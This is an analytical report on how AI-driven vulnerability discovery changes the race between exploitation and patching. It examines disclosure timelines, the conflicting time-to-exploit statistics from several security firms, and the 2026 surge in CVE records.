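# How automated AI vulnerability discovery changes the race between exploitation and patching

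## What a vulnerability is and the dates that define the race

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect that someone can use to make a program do what its owner did not allow. Attackers look for vulnerabilities to use, while software makers and independent researchers look for the same ones to remove. This search long required slow, expensive work by skilled people. AI systems have made it much cheaper, and the question is whether attackers or defenders gain more from that. Open-source software is especially important because anyone can read its code and much other software contains it.

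The survey *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations a stronger model for defensive work through Project Glasswing. That year, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also became able to find and confirm flaws unaided.

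*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) treats security as a contest in which finding a vulnerability helps a defender only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Fixing a thousand flaws that nobody would have attacked leaves users no safer. Who gains from AI vulnerability discovery depends on the order of a few events in the life of each flaw and the time between them, rather than on the number of flaws found.

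### From a mistake to an installed fix

A vulnerability starts with a developer's mistake, in new code or in a change to old code, and can go unnoticed for years. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, distinguishes five roles once someone finds a vulnerability: the finder, the reporter who notifies the vendor, the vendor who makes or maintains the product, the deployer who has to install the fix, and a coordinator who helps the others work together. One person can fill several roles. In open source, the vendor is a maintainer, a person or team responsible for the project and often unpaid. The finder may be an outside researcher, an employee of the vendor, an AI system, or an attacker, who has a strong reason not to report it.

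After a report, the maintainer checks that the flaw is real, writes and tests a patch, and releases a patched version. Disclosure makes the flaw public, usually through a security advisory. Deployers then install the new version. The fix spreads gradually over many installations, each with its own date. Models of this process often treat installation as one event, which CERT/CC concedes is a simplification.

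At any time after discovery, someone may write an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. Researchers also write exploits to prove to a vendor that a flaw is real, so the existence of an exploit does not mean an attack has happened. Exploitation in the wild means an observed attack on a real system without the owner's permission. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses slightly wider criteria. They include failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do, but exclude scanning, security research and the publication of an exploit.

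A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before its public disclosure or before a fix exists. An n-day is one they use after disclosure, usually when a fix is already available. Deployers can usually defend against an n-day by installing the fix, but a zero-day often has no fix, so they need other defences.

### Which dates leave a public record

The main public trace of a flaw is its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, an entry with a standard identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. The CVE Program authorizes organizations such as large vendors, open-source projects and independent security firms to issue the identifiers. Issuers usually reserve an identifier as soon as they have accepted a report or checked that the flaw is real, but they publish the record only when the vulnerability becomes public. Mosk uses the days between reservation and publication as a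 lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure. A published record usually, but not always, comes with a fix. Researchers whose report a vendor ignores can turn to an independent issuer for an identifier and make the flaw public themselves.

CISA and the security firm VulnCheck each keep a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), and VulnCheck's is larger. CISA adds a flaw when it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. US federal agencies use CISA's catalogue to decide what to repair first, and Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reported a new directive in June 2026 that requires them to prioritise by real-world risk instead of severity scores. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates every day how likely each CVE is to be exploited in the next 30 days.

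Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected the machine-readable evidence on 3,758 vulnerabilities with signs of exploitation and counted how many had a date for each event, which shows how much of a flaw's timeline an outsider can reconstruct from such records.

| Event | Who acts | Date in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Developer | None; records list affected versions without dates |
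| Discovery | Finder | 9.6%, nearly all of them the day one Linux distributor learned of the flaw |
| Report | Reporter | 0% |
| Fix | Maintainer or distributor | 15.7% |
| Disclosure | Maintainer, issuer or finder | 98.1% |
| Attack | Attacker | Nearly all, since the set contains only exploited flaws; mostly the day of a catalogue listing |
| Installation | Deployer | None; each organization knows only its own |

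The empty cells limit what anyone can measure from these records. Without a report date, nobody can compute how long a maintainer took, so that figure has to come from programmes that publish the timelines of their own reports. A vulnerability with no fix date may still have a fix. Of the 3,168 vulnerabilities without a dated fix, 821 had a link that somebody had tagged as a patch, but the format has no field for its release date.

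Dates of attack are the least reliable, although they look complete. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 2,401 of 3,756 attack dates were just the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability, and only 875 were first detections by honeypots or similar sensors. Catalogues also list vulnerabilities in batches. CISA entered 287 on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened, and attacks on them had started earlier, in many cases probably years earlier. An accurate listing date is therefore the latest day exploitation can have begun, so the time from disclosure to listing tends to overstate how long attackers took.

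Confusing exploit code with its use in attacks can cause even larger errors. In the first version of the same data, one collection program recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and these records made up 40% of all the attack dates. After the correction, the number of vulnerabilities that seemed to have been exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

### Coordinated disclosure and its 90 days

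A finder who wants a flaw repaired has to decide whom to tell and when. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) contrasts three practices. In direct disclosure, the finder and the vendor negotiate in private and may never tell anyone else. In full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw and may not warn the vendor. Coordinated disclosure, the usual practice today, lies between them. The finder reports the flaw privately, sometimes through a coordinator, and the maintainer gets a fixed period to release a fix before the details become public. This period is commonly 90 days, and the deadline discourages the maintainer from putting off the repair.

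Waiting 90 days is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues point out that the practice assumes discoveries are rare, and they cite an older estimate that other people find about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities within a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 90-day wait is under 2%.

In November 2026 two organizations that report many vulnerabilities abandoned this presumption. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027 or later. The company says it made the change because the chance is growing that different models will find the same bug, and because it already sees more rediscovery. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for severe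 flaws in widely used products, is moving more slowly. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) cuts the team's wait between report and publication from 90 days to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

The two policies differ on how long to withhold details after a fix. Project Zero used to wait up to 30 more days so that users could install the update, but it no longer does. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so silence after the release protects nobody and creates a false sense of secrecy. Zero delay between patch and exploitation is a planning assumption rather than a measurement, and Silvanovich calls it a reasonable but imperfect model of attackers. Anthropic still withholds full technical details after a patch, though for 30 days instead of 45.

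Shorter disclosure periods have drawbacks, so Project Zero phases them in. Vendors told the team that a sudden change would expose flaws they could not yet fix in time. They also feared that staff would fix the flaws with the nearest deadlines before more severe ones, and that vendors unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can only be fixed by changing a technical standard.

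### Why open source is a special case

A company that sells closed software can prepare a fix privately and publish it together with the advisory. An open-source maintainer normally makes the change in a public repository, where anyone can read it before the fixed version is released. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, a large collection of reusable Java components. For 43% of them the fix was silent, meaning that the change was public but nothing in it mentioned a vulnerability. For the other 57% the fix was transparent, with a link to a public discussion or report.

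A transparent fix warns the projects that depend on the component, but it also alerts attackers. A silent fix follows the usual guidelines for coordinated disclosure, but it gives those projects no reason to update quickly, and it protects them only as long as attackers don't recognize it as a security fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this protection is weakening because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

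Some open-source communities never accepted long secrecy. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026), a message to the oss-security mailing list, gives 14 days as the longest private period for flaws reported to such lists. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers have gone further and now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Lbath and colleagues also describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the private period ended. The 90-day wait rests on the assumption that such collisions are rare, though one case cannot show how often they happen.

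The order of events also varies. Hasan and colleagues could date every step for 593 of the Maven vulnerabilities. In about 82% of these, a fixed release existed before the US National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw. In the rest, users could read about the flaw before they could install a fix. Late fixes may be more common elsewhere. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of Python packages in which 41% of the vulnerabilities were fixed only after public disclosure.

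Even a prompt release does not reach users directly. Most open-source components are dependencies, which other programs include and whose flaws they inherit. After the maintainer releases a fixed version, each project that includes the component must adopt it, test it and ship its own update before users can install the fix. If the component is inside a library that is itself inside a product, there is one more update to wait for. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the first delay, when the fix exists but the products that need it have not yet adopted it, the "upstream patch gap".

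The 832 Maven vulnerabilities each exposed about 53 projects on average, making 44,450 pairs of one vulnerability and one exposed project. Each project had to adopt the fix separately. A tenth of the vulnerabilities accounted for 72% of the pairs, so fixing one popular component can remove a lot of risk, but only after hundreds of teams have applied the fix.

### Three intervals, and why a shorter one may change nothing

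Three intervals describe the race. Time-to-fix is the number of days between reporting a vulnerability to the maintainer and releasing a fix. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the date of either the patch or the CVE record to the first observed attack. It is negative if the attack came first. Installation time is the time from the fix's release until a given system runs the fixed version. Across many systems, installation times form a patch adoption curve, which shows the share of affected installations running the fixed version on each day after its release.

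An invented example shows how the intervals combine. A finder reports a flaw in a library on day 0, and the maintainer releases the fix and the details on day 40. An attacker studies the fix and starts attacking on day 50. A company that uses a product containing the library has the repaired version running on its servers on day 100. Time-to-fix is 40 days, time-to-exploit is 10 and installation time is 60. The company is open to attack for 50 days, from day 50 to day 100.

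| Case | Fix and disclosure | First attack | Installation | Days open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Day 40 | Day 50 | Day 100 | 50 |
| Maintainer 30 days faster | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 70 | 50 |
| Attacker 9 days faster | Day 40 | Day 41 | Day 100 | 59 |
| Installation 20 days faster | Day 40 | Day 50 | Day 80 | 30 |
| Installation 55 days faster | Day 40 | Day 50 | Day 45 | 0 |

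When the maintainer releases the fix 30 days sooner, this company's exposure stays the same, because the attacker learns of the flaw from the fix and also starts 30 days sooner. As long as the attacker learns of the flaw this way, the number of days open to attack is installation time minus time-to-exploit, or zero if the difference is negative, and doesn't depend on time-to-fix. Installing the fix 20 days sooner shortens the exposure, but still leaves 30 days open to an attacker who needs to succeed on only one of them.

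Time-to-fix matters again when the attacker finds the flaw independently. Suppose attacks begin on day 25, whatever the maintainer does. If the maintainer releases a fix on day 40 and the company installs it on day 100, the company is open to attack for 75 days. That falls to 45 days if the fix is released on day 10 and installed on day 70. Time-to-exploit, measured from the patch, rises from minus 15 days to plus 15, and the flaw changes from a zero-day to an n-day. Time-to-exploit can therefore increase because maintainers became faster, even if attackers did not become slower.

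## How soon attacks follow disclosure

Security firms give very different figures for how quickly attackers used software flaws in 2025. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, estimates that attacks began a mean of 7 days before the patch. Rapid7 reports a median of 5 days after the flaw was published, and VulnCheck reports a median of 120. Each firm reports that its figure has recently fallen, and press coverage often attributes this to AI. Lbath and colleagues measured the interval in public records up to November 2026 and found no shortening since 2022.

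The figures conflict less than they appear to, because each series measures the time between a different pair of events and covers a different set of flaws. A figure can therefore fall even if no attacker has become faster.

### The main series side by side

Mandiant's series, the longest, measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary of the firm's research, gives a mean of 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and 44 days for 2020 and early 2021. SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year* (2024) gives a mean of 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean fell to minus 1 day for 2024, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives an estimate of minus 7 days for 2025.

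VulnCheck measures the time from the publication of a flaw's CVE record to the earliest evidence of an attack. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 2025, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. Both include every flaw for which evidence of an attack first appeared in the period covered, even if the flaw had been public for years.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue. It includes only flaws that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, became public in the year being measured, and later entered the catalogue. The Zero Day Clock, a website that appeared in early 2026, tracked the time from publication to the first exploit. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* quotes its early medians.

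| Series | Start | End | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | First known attack | Flaws with known attacks; 246 for 2021–2022, 138 for 2023 | Mean of 63 days (2018–2019), 44 (2020 to early 2021), 32 (2021–2022), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), about −7 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE record | Earliest evidence of an attack | Flaws of any age; 884 for 2025, 495 for the first half of 2026 | Median of 120 days (2025) and 80 (first half of 2026) |
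| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Severe flaws from the same year that CISA later listed | Median of 8.5 days (2024) and 5.0 (2025); mean of 61.0 and 28.5 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Publication of the CVE record | CISA listing | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Zero Day Clock, early 2026 | Publication of the CVE record | First exploit or first attack; the definition varied | 3,515 pairs of a CVE and an exploit | Median of 771 days (2018) and 84 (2021) |

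VulnCheck also found evidence of an attack on or before the day of publication for 23.6% of the flaws in its data in 2024, 29.0% in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026. It warns that not all of these flaws are zero-days, since a vendor may publish a flaw, its fix and the news of an attack on the same day.

### What a negative mean shows

The mean estimate of minus 7 days does not by itself support two claims made in Mandiant publications. Kutscher takes it to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released", and *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) concludes that flaws are "often exploited a week before a patch even exists".

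Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws −60, 0, 3, 10 and 12 days after their patches. The mean lag is −7 days, although only one of the five attacks came before its patch. The median is 3 days. If the earliest attack had begun 25 days before its patch instead of 60, the mean would be 0 and the median would still be 3.

A positive mean can mislead in the same way. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers first used 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample (70%) as zero-days. Yet the mean for that year was plus 5 days. Unless Mandiant left some of these flaws out of the average, most of the lags were negative, and a minority of late attacks on patched flaws pulled the mean above zero. Kutscher and Czarniak may well be right that many attacks precede the patch, but the evidence for this is the number of zero-days in Mandiant's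 sample, not the mean. Help Net Security also reports that the three flaws attackers used most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days.

The proportion of zero-days also affects the mean. About 60% of the flaws Mandiant studied from 2020 to 2022 were zero-days, rising to 70% in 2023. Mandiant attributed the rise to both more zero-day attacks and better detection of them, SC Media reports. If attacks began on average 20 days before the patch for zero-days and 100 days after it for n-days, an increase in the share of zero-days from 60% to 70% would lower the mean from 28 days to 16, even if attackers became no faster at exploiting either kind.

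Better detection can also lower the mean by moving the known start of an attack earlier. In September 2025, a group sent extortion emails to users of Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs. Mandiant found evidence that the attackers had been using a flaw in the software since August. Finding earlier evidence shortens the lag for a flaw, or makes it more negative if the flaw was a zero-day.

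CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 figures, reports that organizations often do not disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, so Mandiant has to estimate some dates. These estimates matter little for a fall from 63 days to 5, but they make the difference between minus 1 and minus 7 days hard to interpret.

Some of the decline probably reflects faster attacks. According to Help Net Security's account of the 2023 data, attackers were also exploiting n-days sooner after disclosure. A change in the proportion of zero-days cannot explain this finding, because it covers only n-days.

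### Old flaws and incomplete years

VulnCheck's figure fell from 120 to 80 days within one year, which looks like a large acceleration. The following shares come from the firm's published counts of flaws in each range of lags.

| Time from publication to first evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
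| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |

The share of flaws with an attack by day 31 barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.6%. The share that had been public for more than a year at the first sign of attack fell, which is enough to lower the median lag. In both periods the median lies between 32 and 365 days, so having fewer of the longest lags shifts it towards shorter lags. Attacks slowed among flaws less than a year old at the first sign of attack, with the share attacked by day 31 falling from 60% to 55%.

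The number of old flaws added to the catalogue each year depends partly on VulnCheck's sources. In 2025 VulnCheck added the security company CrowdSec as a source and began using its own decoy systems. New sensors can detect attacks on an old flaw that have gone unnoticed for years, and VulnCheck then records the flaw as newly exploited, with a very long lag. Once this backlog has been recorded, the median may fall again. The published counts do not show how much of the change between 2025 and 2026 came from the new sensors.

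One row of the table does fit with attackers exploiting published flaws sooner. In six months of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 75 flaws that were first attacked 1 to 31 days after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025. Over the same time, attacks on or before the day of publication became less common. Attackers may have switched from zero-days to newly published flaws, or CVE records may have come out earlier relative to the attacks, which would move flaws from one row to the next even if the attacks hadn't changed.

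*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's web version of the report, also groups flaws by the half-year in which their CVE records were published. About 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 had evidence of an attack within 31 days, which Garrity describes as in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Garrity warns that the recent groups are incomplete because evidence often surfaces long after publication.

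That problem affects Rapid7's comparison more directly. A flaw from January 2024 had up to two years to enter CISA's catalogue before the report came out in 2026, while a flaw from December 2025 had a few months at most, so late listings of the newer flaws are missing. Suppose each year's flaws eventually enter the catalogue after 2, 4, 8, 40 and 400 days. With all five counted, the median is 8 days and the mean is 91. If the last flaw has not yet entered the catalogue, the median is 6 days and the mean is 13.5.

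Rapid7's mean for 2024 was 61 days and its median was 8.5, so a few late listings must have raised the mean substantially. Unless late listings had equally long to appear for both years, the 2025 times look shorter than they will turn out to be.

A median of 5 days would also have precedent in Rapid7's data. Rapid7 (2023) examined 50 of the most notable flaws of 2022 and found a median of one day from disclosure to exploitation, with 56% exploited within a week. Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) found a median of under 10 days for each of its annual sets of flaws. The firm chose these flaws for their importance, so attackers probably exploited them sooner than the average severe flaw. Even so, the data show that attacks within a few days of disclosure were common before AI systems could find flaws on their own.

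### Public records from 2022 to 2026

Lbath and colleagues avoid both problems by observing every flaw for the same length of time. They rate what AI systems have done on real software, and they check whether the effects people expect from these systems are visible in public data.

For the ratings, AI agents searched more than 50,000 papers, company reports and incident accounts. Each result received an autonomy level from 0, where the AI system contributes nothing, to 5, where it chooses its own targets and works on them for long periods. It also received grades for correctness, how widely available the system was and the strength of the evidence. Two of the researchers then checked the ratings against the sources and kept 128 dated results.

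For the records part, the team gathered 503 statements about the consequences of AI vulnerability research from AI companies, security firms, maintainers, government agencies and academics. It condensed them into seven questions, including whether exploitation is getting faster. To answer that one, it combined 304,028 CVE records from 2018 to October 2026 with CISA's catalogue of early November and three public collections of exploit code.

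The timing analysis includes only flaws that CISA added to its catalogue within 90 days of the CVE record, and every record had at least 104 days of follow-up. Flaws from 2026 therefore had as much time to qualify as those from 2022, and flaws that had been public for years could not affect the result. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median time from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days, and between 24% and 30% of entries were in the catalogue on or before the day of the record, with no trend in either measure.

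Public exploit code did not appear sooner in 2026 either. It came a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. Such code is also only weakly linked to attacks. SC Media reports that Mandiant found no association in its 2023 data between the publication of exploits and how quickly attackers exploited a vulnerability.

This is the best evidence on the trend since 2022, because all its groups are comparable. But there are several kinds of acceleration it could miss:

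- **Changes within a day or two.** The median is already so short that it has little room to fall. If attackers now need hours where they used to need two days, a series counted in days may hardly move.
- **Slow attacks that become less slow.** An attack that used to come 200 days after publication lies outside the 90-day limit. If it now comes after 60 days, it enters the sample with a long lag and raises the median.
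- **Delays at CISA.** The end date is the day of listing. If attackers became faster while CISA took longer to confirm attacks, the two changes could cancel out.
- **Flaws that CISA does not list.** The agency added 245 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, while VulnCheck added 884. Add-ons for website software make up much of the difference, and attacks on them may follow another pattern.

### The Zero Day Clock

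The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, created by Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* used it to report that the average time to exploitation fell from almost a year in 2021 to little more than a day in 2026, and named AI as the reason. The article says this time runs from a flaw's discovery, but the Clock counts from its publication.

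In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) agrees with the project's aim but attributes most of the trend to uneven data. Jericho, who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, notes that the site defined its measure in two ways. Its main page counted the time from the CVE record to confirmed exploitation, while another page counted the time from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. The earliest description of the method used the first trace of any exploit, including demonstration code on GitHub. A later version excluded this code.

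Start dates were another problem. A CVE record can come out long after a flaw becomes public. Jericho's extreme example is a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that was public in 1983 but has a 1999 CVE identifier. If attacks begin after disclosure but before the CVE record, a calculation based on the record wrongly counts the flaw as a zero-day. The Clock showed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89. Jericho does not claim that VulnDB is complete, and could not trace the cause of the difference without the Clock's raw data.

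The chart's data is least reliable for the early years. In 2018 hardly anyone kept a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so researchers had to reconstruct attacks later, and many detection systems had recorded attacks without linking them to a CVE. The lag may also have fallen partly because newer flaws had been observed for less time. If the chart grouped flaws by year of publication, a flaw from 2018 could have a lag of almost eight years when the site appeared, while a flaw from January 2026 could have a lag of only a few weeks.

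The site also predicted that the time would shrink to one minute by 2028. Its early method fitted yearly medians to the curve *a* · e^(−*b* · (year − 2018)), which falls by the same proportion every year. Here *a* is the value for 2018 and *b* sets the speed of the decline. A curve drawn through only the medians for 2018 (771 days) and 2021 (84 days) falls by about 52% a year, reaching 2 days in 2026 and 11 hours in 2028. The fall after 2021 comes from the choice of curve, because this calculation uses no data on attacks after that year.

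By September 2026 the Zero Day Clock's methods had become much more careful. Its chart of exploited flaws by technology starts in 2021 because earlier catalogues are not comparable. The site dates each exploited flaw by when a catalogue first listed it, and its chart comparing severity levels gives each year's flaws the same 90-day observation period. The site shows the number of new CVE records next to the number of exploited flaws but does not divide one by the other, because more organizations can now issue CVE identifiers and the number of records would have grown even if the number of flaws had not.

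Honeypots can supply attack dates for only some kinds of software. The site reports that the honeypots it relies on have detected attacks on only a quarter of the flaws in the catalogues. The share is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems and zero for those in Apple products.

### Whether AI caused the fall

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) presents Rapid7's figures as an effect of AI. Rapid7 attributes the acceleration partly to AI, but also to a growing criminal market in which some groups break into organizations and sell the access to others. Its timing data cannot separate these causes because publication and listing dates contain no information about the attackers' tools.

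Automated discovery did not cause most of the fall in Mandiant's mean time to exploit. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 in 2023, which accounts for 83% of its 70-day fall by 2025. According to Lbath and colleagues, AI systems were not yet finding vulnerabilities in real software in 2023, and the first agents that could plan such work and find zero-days appeared in 2024. More zero-day attacks, better detection and faster use of n-days by human attackers are enough to explain the direction of the earlier change.

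AI could have contributed to the last 12 days of the decline. Kutscher doubts it was the main cause and writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which "breaches were the direct result of AI". The firm saw attackers use AI for reconnaissance, deception and malware, but traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organizational failures. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

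AI may be affecting attackers even though the medians have stayed flat since 2022. In laboratory tests, models have turned published fixes into working exploits within hours. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept pace with a larger number of severe findings, or that attackers may not yet use AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues record. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

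Any effect of AI has also had little time to appear. The newest flaws in the timing analysis date from mid-July 2026, about three months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Attackers could not download a model of similar strength until August, when Z.ai released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview in a test of exploit writing.

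## How many disclosed flaws are attacked, and what exploit prediction adds

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. October 2026 had 16,949, almost four times as many as January. At October's pace, the year's total would pass 100,000 in the second half of November. At the end of September, experts still projected 96,000 for the whole year, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

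Attackers exploit only a small fraction of published flaws. The number they exploit has grown, but more slowly than the number published, so the growth in published flaws alone is a poor measure of how much more danger users face.

### Where the additional records come from

Two thirds of the increase came from six of the organizations that issue CVE records: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, Microsoft, the Linux kernel project and Google's Chrome team. Microsoft's monthly security release grew from about 100 advisories before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), published by Cisco's threat intelligence unit Talos. Dontje attributes most of the new findings to AI models working through old code in widely used products.

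Lbath and colleagues found that the number of records software owners published about flaws in their own code rose 2.8 times in 2026, after growing by at most 1.3 times a year since 2019. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose only 1.6 times. Because owners already had access to their code, Lbath and colleagues infer that they have gained the most from AI discovery so far. That favours defenders, provided users install the fixes.

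Nobody knows how many of the flaws AI found. Lbath and colleagues found 268 records from 2025 that credited an AI system with the discovery, and 2,290 from January to October 2026. Even in 2026 these made up less than 3% of all records. Most records name no tool, so the true number is probably much higher. AI isn't the only cause of the growth. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions issuers clearing their backlogs, wider use of GitHub's security advisories and the growing amount of software.

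The count also omits some flaws. On 5 October, Empirical Security, a company that models exploitation, found at least 1,983 CVE identifiers that were public elsewhere but had no published record.

### Severity and age

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, with 7 to 8.9 classed as High and 9 or more as Critical. Lbath and colleagues found that 46% of scored records were High or Critical in 2025, and 56% from July to October 2026. The increase remains when they compare only the same issuers or only the same types of flaw, so a change in who publishes records cannot explain it.

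Severe flaws at least ten years old also came to light more often. From July to October 2026, their monthly number was 6 to 11 times the 2025 level, depending on the kind of software. Most of this increase comes from the growth in all records. Among flaws of known age, the share of old ones rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most Linux kernel flaws but for only 2 to 3% of the others, so the result may not hold for software in general.

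A CVSS score describes how much damage a flaw allows and how hard it is to exploit, but neither shows whether anyone will attack it. Attackers also care about how many systems run the software, whether they can reach those systems from the internet, and whether they already have a working exploit.

### Exploited flaws have increased more slowly

Three organizations have compared exploitation with the growth in vulnerability records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. VulnCheck compares the first half of 2026 with earlier half-years. Cisco Talos's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) compares CVE records with additions to CISA's catalogue through September.

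| Source | What it counts as exploited | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Flaws both published and attacked in the period: 127 in 2025, 141 in January–August 2026 | 67% per month | Monthly number doubled between January and August 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age with the first evidence of an attack: 495 in the first half of 2026 | 10% over the previous half-year | 45% over the previous half-year |
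| Rosendahl | Flaws of any age that CISA added to its catalogue | 37% over a year earlier | 105% over a year earlier |

Google's second total is close to its first but covers only eight months, so the monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6, or about 66%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's growth as almost 100%, which must rest on a different comparison.

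Most of Google's increase came from n-days. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. Google's researchers consider it possible that attackers now use language models to study patches and announcements, and so exploit n-days more quickly. The counts are consistent with that, but they don't show which tools attackers used.

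In Rosendahl's comparison, the ratio of catalogue additions to records fell by about a third, because additions grew by a factor of 1.37 while records grew by a factor of 2.05. Users still faced 37% more newly listed flaws, though the increase would have been 105% if the ratio had stayed the same. A small or falling share is therefore not reassuring when the number of records grows this fast. The ratio in VulnCheck's data has been falling for longer, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025 and 1.4% for the first half of 2026.

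CISA's additions may now be catching up. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* reported growth of only 13% at mid-year, but growth over the first nine months was 37%. If CISA added flaws at an even pace in 2025, additions in the third quarter were about 85% higher than a year earlier. That is only about 50 extra flaws, and CISA often lists flaws in batches, so the increase could partly be due to timing. The increase would also fit a delay of some months between disclosure and exploitation.

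The number of exploited flaws is also different from the number of attacks. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, summarizes Talos's argument that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can use the same ones against many organizations. Attacks could therefore become far more common while the number of exploited flaws hardly changed. Attackers could also exploit more flaws without breaking into more organizations, if they replace old flaws with new ones.

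### Why one source reports 0.23% and another 1.4%

In Google's data, attackers exploited 0.23% of the vulnerabilities published in 2026, according to Markovic. VulnCheck's figure is 1.4%, six times as high, mainly because of two differences in method.

VulnCheck divides the number of flaws with new evidence of exploitation in a half-year by the number of records published in that half-year. Many of the 495 exploited flaws were published earlier, so they count in the numerator but not in the denominator. Counting only the roughly 200 new flaws attacked within 31 days, out of roughly 35,000 records, lowers the share by a factor of about 2.5, to 0.6%. The 0.6% is a little too low because it also omits new flaws that attackers first used after more than a month.

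The 0.6% and 0.23% figures differ by a similar factor, probably because VulnCheck collects evidence more widely. In its data, 79 sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw. Patchstack, a company that protects WordPress websites, was first most often, and flaws in website software made up a third of the total. VulnCheck also watched attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its own decoy systems, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

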